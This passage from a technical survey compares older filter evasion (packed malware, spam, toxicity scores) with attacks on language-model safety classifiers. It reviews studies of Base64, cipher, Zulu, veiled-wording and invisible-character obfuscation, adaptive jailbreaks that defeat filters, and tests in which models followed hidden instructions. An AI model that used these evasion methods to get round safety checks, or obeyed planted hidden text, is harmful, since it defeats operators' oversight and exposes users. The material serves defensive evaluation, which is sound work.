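Some companies tried to avoid unpacking by treating the packer itself as a sign of malware. VirusBuster began doing this in December 2006. Virus Bulletin's *Exepacker blacklisting* (2007) calls the practice the most controversial subject at that year's antivirus testing workshop in Reykjavik. Supporters said that most uses of packers were for malware. Opponents objected that the scanner was classifying a program without any information about its main code.

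Figures in Dark Reading's *Unpacking Packed Malware* support the opponents, at least on a rule that blocks every packed program. In one collection of recent programs, 37% of the malware was packed, but so was 6% of the harmless software. Suppose 1 program in 100 is malicious. Out of 10,000 programs, the rule would block 37 of the 100 malicious ones and 594 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 94% of the blocked programs would be harmless, and 63 malicious programs would still get through. An operator considering blocking every message that contains encoded text should do the same calculation with figures from its own users.

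Antivirus companies increasingly judged programs by what they do when they run. A program that encrypts someone's documents has to open and overwrite the files, however many layers of packing it arrived in, and software on the user's machine can watch for this and stop the program. Adding a new layer of packing is easy once someone has written the tool, but it doesn't change what the malware does, so repacking alone is no longer enough to evade detection. Malware writers can still adapt by delaying those actions or imitating legitimate programs.

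### Spam filters

The first widely used spam filters blocked messages containing words from a list. Spammers misspelt the words, replaced letters with digits or put punctuation between the letters. Filters then converted these variants back to the original word, so that "h0liday" and "h.o.l.i.d.a.y" both counted as "holiday". This is character folding with a home-made table, which covers only the substitutions that somebody has entered.

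Filters that learned from examples were harder to beat with a single misspelling because they weighed all the words in a message. Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words, which no decoder can help against. The simulation by Dalvi and colleagues showed how well this could work against an ordinary filter. In the mid-2000s many spammers also moved their text into pictures. Some filters added another kind of decoder, software that reads text in images, and spammers distorted the pictures until the software failed but people could still read them.

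Mail providers came to rely much more on who had sent a message. Shared lists of addresses that send spam already existed in the 1990s, but a spammer could forge the sender's name. Two later standards, SPF and DKIM, made forgery harder. Under SPF, the owner of an internet domain publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. DKIM attaches a cryptographic signature that links a message to a domain. Providers can now keep a record of each domain's past behaviour, and a spammer can't easily pose as a domain with a good record. Providers can also count how many people receive nearly the same message and how many of them report it as spam.

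In terms of the earlier example with five obfuscations, these signals increase the effort needed for the easiest attack that still works. A spammer can invent a new misspelling in seconds, but building a good reputation requires sending mail that people want for a long time, and a single large spam run can destroy it. Spammers adapted by sending from hijacked home computers and stolen accounts, so they can still get round the filters, but each new identity takes effort to obtain and may not last long.

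Much of reputation's effect depends on volume, however. Only a tiny fraction of recipients respond to spam, so spammers have to send a very large number of similar messages to make money, and these are easy to notice. A person who wants one dangerous answer from a chatbot can stop after the first success and may never build up a record. Reputation is therefore likely to work better against people who sell access to a jailbreak or repeat it thousands of times than against a careful individual.

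### Toxicity filters

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, worked with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team to build Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a comment is. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes its design. The developers collected millions of comments from publishers and had panels of ten people rate each one from "very toxic" to "very healthy". They then trained a model to predict toxicity, defined roughly as rudeness or unreasonableness that would make someone leave a discussion. The New York Times planned to use the scores to flag abusive comments for its moderators.

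A website could show commenters a toxicity score as they typed. This was meant to encourage politeness, but it also let people who wanted to post abuse see immediately how each edit changed the score. Hosseini and colleagues found that small changes could substantially lower a toxic comment's score while leaving it readable.

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) responded with a normaliser in *Shielding Google's Language Toxicity Model Against Adversarial Attacks*. They divided the attacks into obfuscation, a term they used more narrowly to mean typographical changes to offensive words, and polarity changes, which negate the offensive statement. Their system restored altered words to their standard spelling before sending the comment to Perspective. On about 24,000 distorted comments, this largely recovered the toxicity scores but roughly doubled the processing time.

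That is good evidence that a text-cleaning step can undo the distortions it was designed for. But the test was static, because Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano generated the distortions themselves and nobody changed them in response to the cleaner. They expected new distortions to appear. Negation is also a different problem from misspelling, because "You are not a fool" contains nothing to restore, and its score depends on how well the classifier handles "not".

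Later research found the same problem with changes that readers can't see. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) found that three invisible changes to a text were enough to break most of the language systems tested. It recommended that such systems routinely clean their input, as other software does. The Unicode folding described earlier can handle many of these changes.

Google also changed the classifier. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that processes text character by character instead of looking up words and word fragments in a fixed vocabulary. A misspelling then changes only part of the model's input, whereas before it could turn a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. This improved the handling of spelling but did not solve the problem of toxic language in plain wording. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras,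 Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) tested the updated Perspective on new examples chosen for difficulties of meaning and still found serious weaknesses in several categories of toxic language.

### How a language model differs from earlier receivers

In each of these contests, a disguise was useful only if the person or program receiving it could recover what the filter had missed.

| Filter | What recovers the hidden content | What it can undo |
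|---|---|---|
| Network monitor | The receiver's operating system and applications | Whatever their fixed rules for packets accept |
| Antivirus scanner | A processor | Any packing for which the file supplies exact unpacking instructions |
| Spam or toxicity filter | A human reader | Disguises that people can see through without much effort |
| Safety classifier | The target model, or the user for an encoded reply | Encodings learned in training, and new ones explained in the message |

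Spammers have to keep their messages readable at a glance, because few people will decode Base64 to read an advert. A spam filter that imitates a casual reader therefore covers most of what matters. An AI safety classifier has a harder task, because the target model can decode text that no casual reader would attempt.

The target model can also learn a code that didn't exist before the conversation. The private code in which "7" stood for "hello" failed only because the model hadn't been given the rule. If the message also explains the rule, the model can apply it. The toy classifier would catch an explanation that contained the word "hello", but a list of decoders can't include one for a code invented after the list was written. A mail program can't learn a code this way, and a processor can't acquire a new instruction from a file that describes one.

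Packed malware is the closest earlier parallel to a message that explains its own code, because a packed file also carries the means of undoing its disguise. But the unpacking routine consists of exact instructions for a known processor, so an analyst can run them in an emulator and normally get the same result. An explanation in ordinary language has no such exact meaning, and whether a reader can follow it depends on the reader's ability. The surest way to find out how the target model will interpret a message is therefore to run that model or an equally capable one, which takes far more computation than running a decoder.

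Handley and colleagues recognised a limit of this kind in their own field. They wrote that if an attacker controls the machines at both ends of a connection, a monitor or normaliser can do little to stop them from communicating through encrypted or otherwise hidden channels. An attacker can put a target model in a similar position without breaking into it, because the model follows reasonable instructions about how to interpret a message, which is part of what makes it useful. Sharma and colleagues addressed this problem by training their input classifier against coded communication.

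The traffic normaliser's main advantage only partly carries over to chatbots. Passing the decoded text to the target model preserves that advantage for every encoding the normaliser can reverse, but text in an unfamiliar code goes through unchanged. Handley and colleagues could drop or repair invalid packets because a published specification defines a valid packet header, but there is no such specification for English messages. To get the same guarantee, an operator would have to restate every message in plain language and give the target model only the restatement, which would make the chatbot much less useful to anyone who needs help with the exact text.

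Antivirus companies benefited from watching how programs behaved, which is roughly equivalent to checking the target model's reply. If the reply is in plain language, an output classifier can check it regardless of how the attacker disguised the request. Malware, however, has to do its damage on a machine where the antivirus software can observe it, and it can't use encoding to hide that it is overwriting a file. A chatbot's reply may be encoded, and it does no harm until somebody uses it, usually somewhere the operator can't observe.

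## How well do decoders work against the obfuscations they were built for?

Decoders usually work when a message uses the encoding they were built for. The most direct evidence comes from DecipherGuard, in which Yang and colleagues put three decoders in front of Llama Guard. This system blocked 98.74% of harmful requests written in Base64, compared with 2.55% for Llama Guard alone. The decoders don't account for all of the improvement, because Yang and colleagues also gave the classifier extra training. They tested the system only on kinds of attack that they had prepared it for.

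### How DecipherGuard processes a message

The program first tries to decode the message as Base64. If that fails and a language detector identifies the text as Zulu, Google's translation service translates it into English. Any other message goes to a Caesar solver, which tries a shift of zero and then up to 25 others, stopping at the first result that the language detector identifies as English. An ordinary English message should pass at shift zero and come out unchanged. For "khoor", the solver reaches "hello" at a shift of 23, provided that the detector recognises the word and hasn't already misclassified an earlier string as English. The system reverses at most one encoding per message, which avoids the extra work of decoding in layers.

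The result goes to Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) using low-rank adaptation. This method leaves each original table of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*, giving new weights *W* + *AB*. A square table in Llama Guard can have 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million values, while *A* and *B* together have 65,536 at the size Yang and colleagues chose. The training took 58 minutes on two graphics cards.

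Yang and colleagues took 1,879 harmful requests from four public collections and applied ten published attacks to each, producing 18,790 attack prompts. Three of the attacks were obfuscations (Base64, a Caesar cipher and translation into Zulu), five wrapped the request in a ready-made template, and two hid it in program code. They used 940 of the prompts for fine-tuning and 15,032 for the final test. They counted a prompt as blocked if the classifier labelled it unsafe.

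| Obfuscation | Blocked by Llama Guard alone | Blocked by DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

This order is unsurprising. Base64 has one exact inverse, while the Caesar solver relies on a language detector to pick the right shift. A Zulu request has been translated into Zulu and back, and either translation may have changed its meaning. Yang and colleagues don't break down the remaining errors, so these explanations are plausible but unconfirmed.

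### How much of the gain comes from decoding

The figures above are for the full system, which combines decoders and fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on all ten attacks.

| Version | Attacks blocked | Combined score | False alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.65% | 75.88% | 0.1% |
| With decoders | 76.23% | 87.26% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 95.64% | 0.9% |
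| With both | 94.05% | 96.44% | 1.1% |

Decoders alone raised the share of blocked attacks by 18.58 percentage points. Each attack makes up a tenth of the test, so if decoders made no difference to the seven attacks that don't use these encodings, the average gain on the three obfuscations would be about 62 points. That would raise the average share blocked from 13% to about 75%.

That is close to the most a decoder could achieve here, because Llama Guard blocked only 81.64% of the same harmful requests in their plain form. A perfect decoder only recovers the plain request, so in the earlier notation *C(N(t(x)))* equals *C(x)*, even where *C(x)* is wrong. The decoder alone therefore could not have produced the 98.74% for Base64, and fine-tuning must have contributed.

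The fine-tuned classifier blocked 92.31% of attacks without decoders, and adding the decoders raised this by only 1.74 points. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different totals, which put the gain at 0.42 points.) By the same arithmetic as before, the fine-tuned classifier must have blocked about 81% of the obfuscated prompts without decoding them.

Llama Guard could have achieved this result without learning to read Base64. Every training example that Yang and colleagues describe was an attack labelled "unsafe", and about 280 of the 940 used one of the three obfuscations. A classifier can do well on such examples by treating anything that looks like Base64 as unsafe. If Llama Guard learned that rule, it would also block harmless Base64 strings, and only a test with harmless encoded text would reveal the problem.

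### False alarms and delay

Yang and colleagues combine blocking and false alarms in one score, which they call Overall Guardrail Performance (OGP):

OGP = √(DSR × (1 − FAR))

The defence success rate (DSR) is the share of attacks blocked, and FAR is the false alarm rate. Rearranging the formula for OGP gives FAR = 1 − OGP² / DSR. For the full system, FAR is 1 − 0.9644² / 0.9405, or about 1.1%. With decoders alone, it is about 0.1%, the same as for Llama Guard without decoders. Of the 2,000 harmless messages in the test, the full system therefore blocked about 22 and the decoder-only version about 2. Nearly all the extra false alarms came from fine-tuning.

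The full system's combined score would rise only from 96.4% to 96.9% if it had the false alarm rate of the decoders alone. But an operator that receives a million harmless messages a day would block about 1,000 of them at that rate, compared with about 11,000 at the full system's rate.

The decoders also add little delay. The median time to label a message rose from 333 to 370.7 milliseconds, an increase of 11%. Almost all the extra time goes to the Caesar solver, which takes 37 milliseconds because it may call the language detector after every shift. The Base64 step takes 0.2 milliseconds and the Zulu step 0.5. The Zulu time is too short to include a call to an online translation service, so a message actually in Zulu probably takes longer.

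### What the test of DecipherGuard leaves open

Each of the three obfuscations in the test had a matching decoder. The results therefore show how well the decoders reverse these encodings, but not how often attackers would use them. Fine-tuning had a similar advantage, since its training examples came from the same ten attacks as the test. All ten attacks also started from the same 1,879 requests, and the paper doesn't describe separating the requests used in training from those used in the test. The same request could have appeared in training in Base64 and in the test in a Caesar cipher. A test on families of obfuscation that the developers had left out of training would be more informative.

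The test was also static, because Yang and colleagues chose attacks that need no feedback from a target model and nobody revised them after seeing DecipherGuard. Under threats to validity, they acknowledge that they fine-tuned the system for these attacks, and leave other attacks and requests to future work. They don't report an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the defence under test.

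The harmless messages came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions for training language models. An operator can learn little from the false alarm rate on such messages about how often programmers who paste in Base64 or customers who write in Zulu would trigger false alarms. The test also had no target model, so nobody knows how many of the missed attacks would have produced a useful answer.

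Research on detectors of machine-written text also shows that normalisation works much better when the step matches the disguise. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that look-alike letters fooled one such detector in 41% of cases. As with the Cyrillic о in "hello", NFKC folding made no difference, but a table of common look-alikes cut the figure to 2%. The detector was poor, labelling 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written at its default setting, but the experiment is still useful evidence that the table removed the disguise.

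*NormDetect* (2026) describes a less complete recovery. Its detector caught 75.5% of unedited machine-written documents, but only 4.2% of those with look-alike letters and 2.0% of those with invisible characters. After folding, it caught 56.3% of the documents with look-alike letters and 62.0% of those with invisible characters. False alarms stayed at 7 in 7,521 human-written documents.

Some published safety classifiers have fewer decoders than DecipherGuard. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) describes a system that decodes only Base64, and applies the decoder if the text is long enough, has a high enough share of characters from the Base64 alphabet and decodes without an error. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) also decodes Base64, and looks for two other attack patterns. Its classifier works from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Without decoding,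 a harmful Base64 message has a similar embedding to a harmless one.

### Fifteen classifiers without decoders

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether classifiers can interpret obfuscated text by themselves. They compared 15 classifiers, including 13 purpose-built ones and two versions of Mistral, a general language model, instructed to do the same job. They altered 100 clearly unsafe requests and 100 harmless ones with typos, disguised keywords and three ciphers. They also wrote veiled versions of the unsafe requests by hand, using euphemism, metaphor and ambiguity, because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

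Bassani and Sanchez tested Llama Guard 3, in the same 8-billion-parameter version that Yang and colleagues used, on the 100 unsafe requests. It missed 1 in plain form, 32 when the wording was veiled and 74 in a Caesar cipher. It missed 20 when they used the most effective of five kinds of typo for each request. When they used the most effective of the three ciphers for each request, 12 of the 15 classifiers missed all 100.

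The other three did better, but in two of the three ciphers each also blocked at least 94% of the harmless requests, so they were not reading the ciphers reliably. The clearest case is the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian 3, which blocked every message in one cipher and none in another, harmful or not, so the label depended only on the encoding. Without the harmless set, the first result would have looked like perfect detection. These results make it more likely that DecipherGuard's fine-tuning also taught Llama Guard to recognise what encoded text looks like.

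Typos caused a milder version of the same problem. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 5% of unsafe requests with typos, but they blocked between 7% and 62% of harmless ones, depending on the model and the kind of typo.

An operator can also use the unusual look of encoded text to detect it. *Broken-Token* (2025) measures the average number of characters per token. Language models store common words as single long tokens but break encoded text into many short ones, so a low average is a sign of encoding. With a suitable threshold, the method distinguishes obfuscated from ordinary text with about 99.4% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on how the model divides text into tokens. It adds almost no computation, since the system has to split the text into tokens anyway, and it doesn't need a decoder for each encoding. But it doesn't show whether the hidden content is harmful, so an operator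 that blocks everything it flags will also block harmless text, just as antivirus companies that blocked every packed program also blocked harmless ones.

Some classifiers seem to recognise particular attacks instead of the requests inside them. The 2-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian 3 missed none of the unsafe requests in one published set of attack templates. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the templates but kept the same logic, it missed up to 98%. They suspect that the developers had trained it on the original templates or similar ones. DecipherGuard's fine-tuning could have the same weakness, which its test would not have shown.

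Veiled wording contains no encoding for a decoder to reverse. The 15 classifiers missed between 3% and 51% of the veiled requests, with a median of 34%. Bassani and Sanchez didn't write veiled versions of the harmless requests, so the classifiers with the lowest miss rates may simply have flagged indirect language, whether or not the request was harmful.

They caution that, with only 100 very unsafe requests, a bad result reveals a weakness, but a good one doesn't show that a classifier would work on subtler material. They also note that the target model may not answer a request the classifier misses. They didn't test commercial services, but Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, tested six prominent protection systems, including ones from Microsoft and Meta, and reported evasion rates of up to 100%.

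### Complete systems with filters at both ends

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, view safety classifiers, which they call filters, much more favourably. They argue that earlier research exaggerated the danger of jailbreaks by attacking target models without the filters that real services put around them. Their test used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. They ran ten published attacks against seven target models and checked prompts and replies with six filters, one of which could examine only prompts.

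The pass rate is the share of harmful requests for which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the reply. Without a filter, one automated attack got harmful answers from the model Mistral-7B for 98% of the requests. With Llama Guard checking both prompts and replies, the pass rate was 8%. It was 1% with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the filter, 28% with OpenAI's moderation service and 55% with a filter called InjecGuard. Pass rates also count harmless replies, such as refusals, so the share of successful attacks may be lower than these figures but can't be higher.

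Xin and colleagues found that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. But PromptGuard, one of the six filters, also flagged every harmless request in a separate test without jailbreaks, so its near-perfect detection has no practical value. o3 flagged 99% of the plain harmful requests and 14% of the harmless ones, but took about seven seconds and cost about one US cent per sample. Llama Guard was more practical, flagging 96% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones in about 0.03 seconds per sample.

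The 6% is far above the false alarm rate of about 0.1% that the same family of classifiers had on Alpaca. Xin and colleagues chose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a history of bomb technology. An operator whose customers ask about medicine, crime or war should expect a rate closer to 6%.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because Bassani and Sanchez checked only the request, whereas Xin and colleagues also checked the reply. Both studies tested an attack that encrypts the request and supplies the means of decrypting it in the same message. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, Llama Guard missed between 44% and 65% of these prompts, depending on the target model. When it also checked the replies, between 13% and 45% of the attacks escaped both checks. The target model had decoded the request, and some of its replies were plain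 enough for the filter to recognise.

The studies also chose their attacks differently. Bassani and Sanchez tried eight variants of this attack on Llama Guard 3, which missed between 16% and 81% of the requests, depending on the variant. When they counted only the most effective variant for each request, Llama Guard 3 missed 87%. That second measure is a fair model of someone who can try again after a failure. Xin and colleagues mainly used attacks designed to fool target models, not filters. Many of the resulting prompts were easy for a filter to catch because they still stated the harmful aim in readable English.

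Results for Llama Guard vary enormously even before anyone adapts an attack to it.

| Study | Harmful prompts | Blocked by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Bassani and Sanchez | 100 clearly unsafe requests | 99% |
| Xin and colleagues | 417 plain requests | 96% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,879 plain requests | 81.64% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same requests in ten kinds of attack | 57.48% |

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found even lower rates. Three Llama Guard models blocked between 4.5% and 21.8% of his harmful prompts, most of which were previously published jailbreaks. Differences in the Llama Guard version and in the instructions researchers give it may also explain part of the gap.

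Young also compared ten classifiers on public prompts and on 145 he wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but 33.8% of the new ones. He suspects that developers had trained their classifiers on the public prompts. The new prompts were also of a different kind, and many presented a harmful request as business or research, so they may have been harder. In either case, a classifier's score on public prompts is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones.

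Xin and colleagues ran their own small adaptive test, and its result is much closer to those of the pessimistic studies. They used an automated attack that rewrites a prompt until a judge model rates the target model's reply as a full success. With OpenAI's moderation service as the filter, this attack succeeded on 28.4% of requests. When they changed the attack to count a reply as a success only if it also passed the filter, the success rate rose to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% with no filter.

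The filter's benefit therefore shrank from 69 percentage points to 9 once the attack was adapted to it. The attack also needed more rounds of rewriting, an average of 3.42 instead of 2.03. Xin and colleagues treat this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking take more effort, which is correct, but one or two more rounds are little extra work for an automated attacker. They call the analysis preliminary. It involved one attack, one target model and a filter that had caught only 77% of plain harmful requests, so a stronger filter might have kept more of its benefit.

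## What errors can a normalisation step introduce?

Yang and colleagues measured DecipherGuard's false alarms on ordinary English messages, which few normalisation steps would alter. Formulas, program code and text in other languages are easier to damage. A useful step can also ruin a message if it runs too early, or it can leave the classifier and the target model with different text. People can attack the normaliser directly, since it processes whatever a stranger sends.

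### Steps in the wrong order

"SGVsbG8=" is Base64 for "Hello". Suppose the toy classifier blocks only the lower-case word "hello", so the normaliser needs both a Base64 decoder and a lower-casing step. If the decoder runs first, the text becomes "Hello" and then "hello", and the classifier blocks it. If lower-casing runs first, the text becomes "sgvsbg8=". Base64 treats capital and small letters as different symbols, so this string decodes to five bytes of noise. The classifier allows the message, and a target model that receives the original can still decode it.

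Folding digits into letters, as spam filters did with "h0liday", can also corrupt Base64 text. If the step turns 8 into B, "SGVsbG8=", which encodes "Hello", becomes "SGVsbGB=", which a lenient decoder reads as "Hell" followed by a backtick.

Computer scientists call a set of rewriting steps confluent if the final result doesn't depend on the order in which the steps run. For two steps *f* and *g* that each run once, this means *f(g(x))* = *g(f(x))* for every text *x*. Lower-casing and Base64 decoding fail this test because "SGVsbG8=" becomes "hello" if it is decoded first, but unreadable bytes if it is lower-cased first.

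The Unicode Consortium designed its four normalisation forms so that applying several in a row is equivalent to applying a single one. For example, NFC followed by NFKC gives the same result as NFKC followed by NFC. The order can still matter, because the last form applied determines whether accented letters end up whole or split. Nobody designed Base64, Caesar ciphers and look-alike tables to work together in this way.

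Sometimes a step has to run more than once. If someone writes Base64 in full-width letters, the decoder may not recognise it unless NFKC runs first. The decoded text may itself contain full-width letters, so NFKC has to run again. Look-alike folding has to run after the decoder because it turns the digit 1 into a lowercase l, which would corrupt the Base64. A workable sequence is therefore NFKC, decoder, NFKC again, look-alike folding and lower-casing. A developer who adds another decoder has to check it against all of these steps, and even five steps that run once each have 120 possible orders.

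The classifier should run after all the normalisation steps. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check an input before converting it to its standard form. In its example, a program accepts only file paths that begin with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes the check. The program then resolves the two dots, which mean "go up one folder", and ends up outside the safe folder. A system that classifies a message before decoding it makes the same mistake.

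MITRE lists checking input before filtering it as a separate weakness. Suppose a message contains "hel", then an invalid byte, then "lo". The classifier finds no "hello", but a later component that discards the invalid byte creates the word. For this reason, the Unicode Standard strongly discourages silently deleting invalid bytes, as *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) points out in a discussion of language model software.

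MITRE also advises programmers not to decode the same input twice. The danger is a second decoding after the check, so a normaliser avoids it by unwrapping nested encodings, such as Base64 inside Base64, before the check. Repeated decoding can still spoil harmless text, though. Web addresses write a space as "%20", and encoding that again gives "%2520". If a programmer asks what "%2520" means and the normaliser decodes it twice, the string becomes a single space. A chatbot operator also cannot follow MITRE's advice completely, because the target model may do some decoding itself.

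### Folding that changes the meaning

Some steps lose information regardless of the order they run in. NFKC turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so 10⁶, a million, becomes 106. It also splits the single character ¼ into 1/4, so 1¼ cups of flour in a recipe becomes 11/4 cups, or two and three-quarters. A home-made table that maps 3 to e turns "MP3" into "MPe".

The Unicode Consortium compares NFKC to converting text to upper case, which helps to identify words but also makes changes that may be inappropriate. For example, a physicist may use a script ℋ and a plain H for two different quantities, and NFKC turns both into H. The Consortium therefore recommends NFC for general text and considers NFKC most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers.

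According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the software for DeepMind's language model Gopher applied NFKC to all text, which turned exponents into ordinary digits in both the training data and the test questions. DeepMind decided to use lossless normalisation forms in future. Keeping quantities intact is also important for a safety classifier that covers chemistry or biology.

A normalisation step that removes accents can make different words identical. Developers who test only on English may not notice, because accents matter little in English. Gorman and Pinter (2024) collected cases from other languages in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*. In Greek, νόμος means "law" and νομός means "county", and without the accent they are the same word. The usual method splits each accented letter with NFD and deletes every character that Unicode classes as a nonspacing mark. In Hindi, that class includes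 several vowel signs, so the method turns फूल (flower) into फल (fruit).

Deleting every invisible character is also harmful. Gorman and Pinter note that Malayalam, Telugu, Marathi and Sinhala use zero-width characters to stop neighbouring letters from merging into the wrong combined form. Both NFKC_Casefold and the skeleton procedure delete these characters. Doing so also breaks up many emoji, such as the female astronaut, which is a woman and a rocket linked by an invisible joiner.

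Gorman and Pinter recommend applying one form of normalisation consistently and, in most cases, leaving accents alone. When they applied NFKC to the training and test data of a Hindi grammar parser, its score rose from 87.09 to 87.38, because the data had contained identical-looking words stored in different ways. Their article is an opinion piece built on selected cases, so it is good evidence that the damage occurs but doesn't show how often.

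*Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) gives some idea of how often normalisation changes a classifier's label. The researchers ran OpenAI's moderation model on 18,373 sentences of informal online text in English, Korean and Vietnamese, before and after putting them into a standard form. The label changed for 385 sentences, or 2.1%. The share flagged rose from 7.02% to 7.63%, a net gain of about 110 sentences, so normalisation must have added a flag to roughly 250 sentences and removed one from roughly 135. The study doesn't report which labels were right, but an operator that classified only the normalised text would lose those 135 flags.

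### Different text for the classifier and the target model

If the classifier receives *N(x)* and the target model receives *x*, either may get something that the other doesn't. Suppose a message contains a visible question about the capital of France and an instruction in invisible characters to write a greeting. A normaliser that deletes invisible characters leaves the classifier with only the question, while the target model receives both parts. Normalisation can also add words that weren't in the message. "Terra" is Italian for "earth", but a Caesar solver that searches for English words could shift it by 13 places and get "green". A classifier that blocked "green" would then block a message that never contained the word.

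Deleting invisible text matters more when the target model can read it. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 trivia questions. Each question contained an instruction, written in invisible characters, to give a different, harmless answer. Graves counted how often the reply contained only the hidden answer, with and without a tool that let the model run Python code.

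| Model | Followed the hidden instruction, no tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These averages overstate how often a model finds hidden text unprompted. In three of the four versions of the test, the developer's instructions to the model mentioned the invisible characters, and in two of those they also explained how to decode them. Without hints or the tool, no model followed the hidden instruction in more than 1.1% of cases. With the tool but no hints, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. With both, it reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

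Someone who plants invisible text in a web page will therefore usually fail unless they can also influence the model's instructions. A user who attacks a chatbot directly can explain in the message how to decode the hidden text, but the input classifier also receives any visible explanation. The hidden instructions in the test were harmless, so it doesn't show how often the models would have refused dangerous ones.

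Models can also read text that invisible characters have broken up. Schwarz asked three models to reproduce such a string, and they returned it without the invisible characters in 40 to 100 of 100 runs, depending on the model. A classifier needs the cleaned text to catch this kind of disguise, but it also needs the original to catch an instruction written entirely in invisible characters, because cleaning deletes it.

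The two models can receive different text even if the operator adds no normalisation steps. A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, and some tokenizers normalise the text first. *TokTier* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B as applying NFC, and Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b as applying no normalisation. If an é arrives as an e plus a separate accent, Qwen3 receives one character and Llama receives two. *TokSuite* (2025) explains that without normalisation, a model's vocabulary may contain two tokens that look the same but have different bytes.

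A tokenizer can also undo the effect of a filter that ran before it. Models use reserved tokens as markers, for instance to show where the user's message begins, and ordinary users shouldn't be able to produce them. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) reports that 27.3% of 16,415 altered spellings of these markers still became reserved tokens when there was no defence. Filters with a list of the markers blocked all the altered spellings, but they also interfered with legitimate text, such as a programmer's question about the markers.

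### Three ways to deal with the mismatch

An operator can remove the difference between what the classifier and the target model read by giving both the normalised text, as a traffic normaliser does on a network. But the target model then works from the wrong quantity of flour and the wrong Hindi word, so the user gets a worse answer.

Passing on decoded text can also turn quoted material into an instruction. Schwarz gave three models a riddle containing a Base64 sentence that they were only supposed to decode. In an early trial, the sentence was the German for "Tell the user the risks of wheat beer". Depending on the model, they went beyond decoding in 8 to 35 of 100 runs. When Schwarz presented the same string as part of a code analysis, none of them did so in 300 runs. If the normaliser has replaced the Base64 with a plain sentence, the target model can't tell that the user was quoting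 an encoded string. An operator who passes on decoded text should at least mark it as quoted.

The second remedy is to classify both *x* and *N(x)* and block the message if either is "not allowed". If the message passes, the target model receives the original, so users lose nothing. The extra computation can be small, because the classifier runs twice only when the two versions differ, and plain ASCII text never changes under any of the four Unicode forms. However, checking both versions can produce more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in each version, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%. In the moderation test on informal text, about 8.4% of sentences were flagged in at least one version, compared with 7.02% for the originals alone.

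Classifying two versions of the text may not be enough when a normaliser has many steps, because the revealing text may appear only partway through. Ten steps that can each be on or off give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An operator can't classify them all, but could classify the text after each decoder, which needs only one extra classifier run per decoder.

A stricter operator could reject any message whose two versions differ, but this would block people who write fractions, Marathi or certain emoji. Rejecting only messages whose labels differ would add nothing to the second remedy, because if the labels differ, one of them is "not allowed" and the message is already blocked.

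Schwarz recommends a narrower measure called dual-view checks, in which the system compares the raw text with the normalised text and raises an alert when normalisation has removed control or formatting characters. The system also records what it removed and applies stricter rules near program code and database queries. Schwarz also suggests "tokenizer parity tests" to check that the classifier and the target model handle invisible characters, look-alikes and changes of writing direction in the same way. He gives no figures for how many attacks these measures would stop. A useful refinement from Graves is to filter the specific patterns that hidden messages use and leave other zero-width characters alone.

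For a general chatbot, classifying both the original and the normalised text looks like the best default. The target model can safely receive NFC text, and alerts about removed characters can trigger a closer check of a message without blocking it. Passing on heavily normalised text makes more sense for a narrow service, such as a toll company's customer assistant, where few users need help with formulas or encoded strings.

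### Attacks on the normaliser

The best-studied attacks on preprocessing target image systems. Most image models accept only a fixed size, so software shrinks larger pictures first. Reducing a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100 leaves 1% as many pixels, and a crude method may ignore the rest. The small picture can then show something different from the large one. Quiring and colleagues proposed a defence specific to image scaling in 2020. The problem has since spread to models that read both images and text. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) studies instructions that such a model can recover only after the picture is resized. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports that attacks adjusted to the model's replies succeeded far more often than fixed ones, and proposes checking whether an image gives consistent results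 at several sizes.

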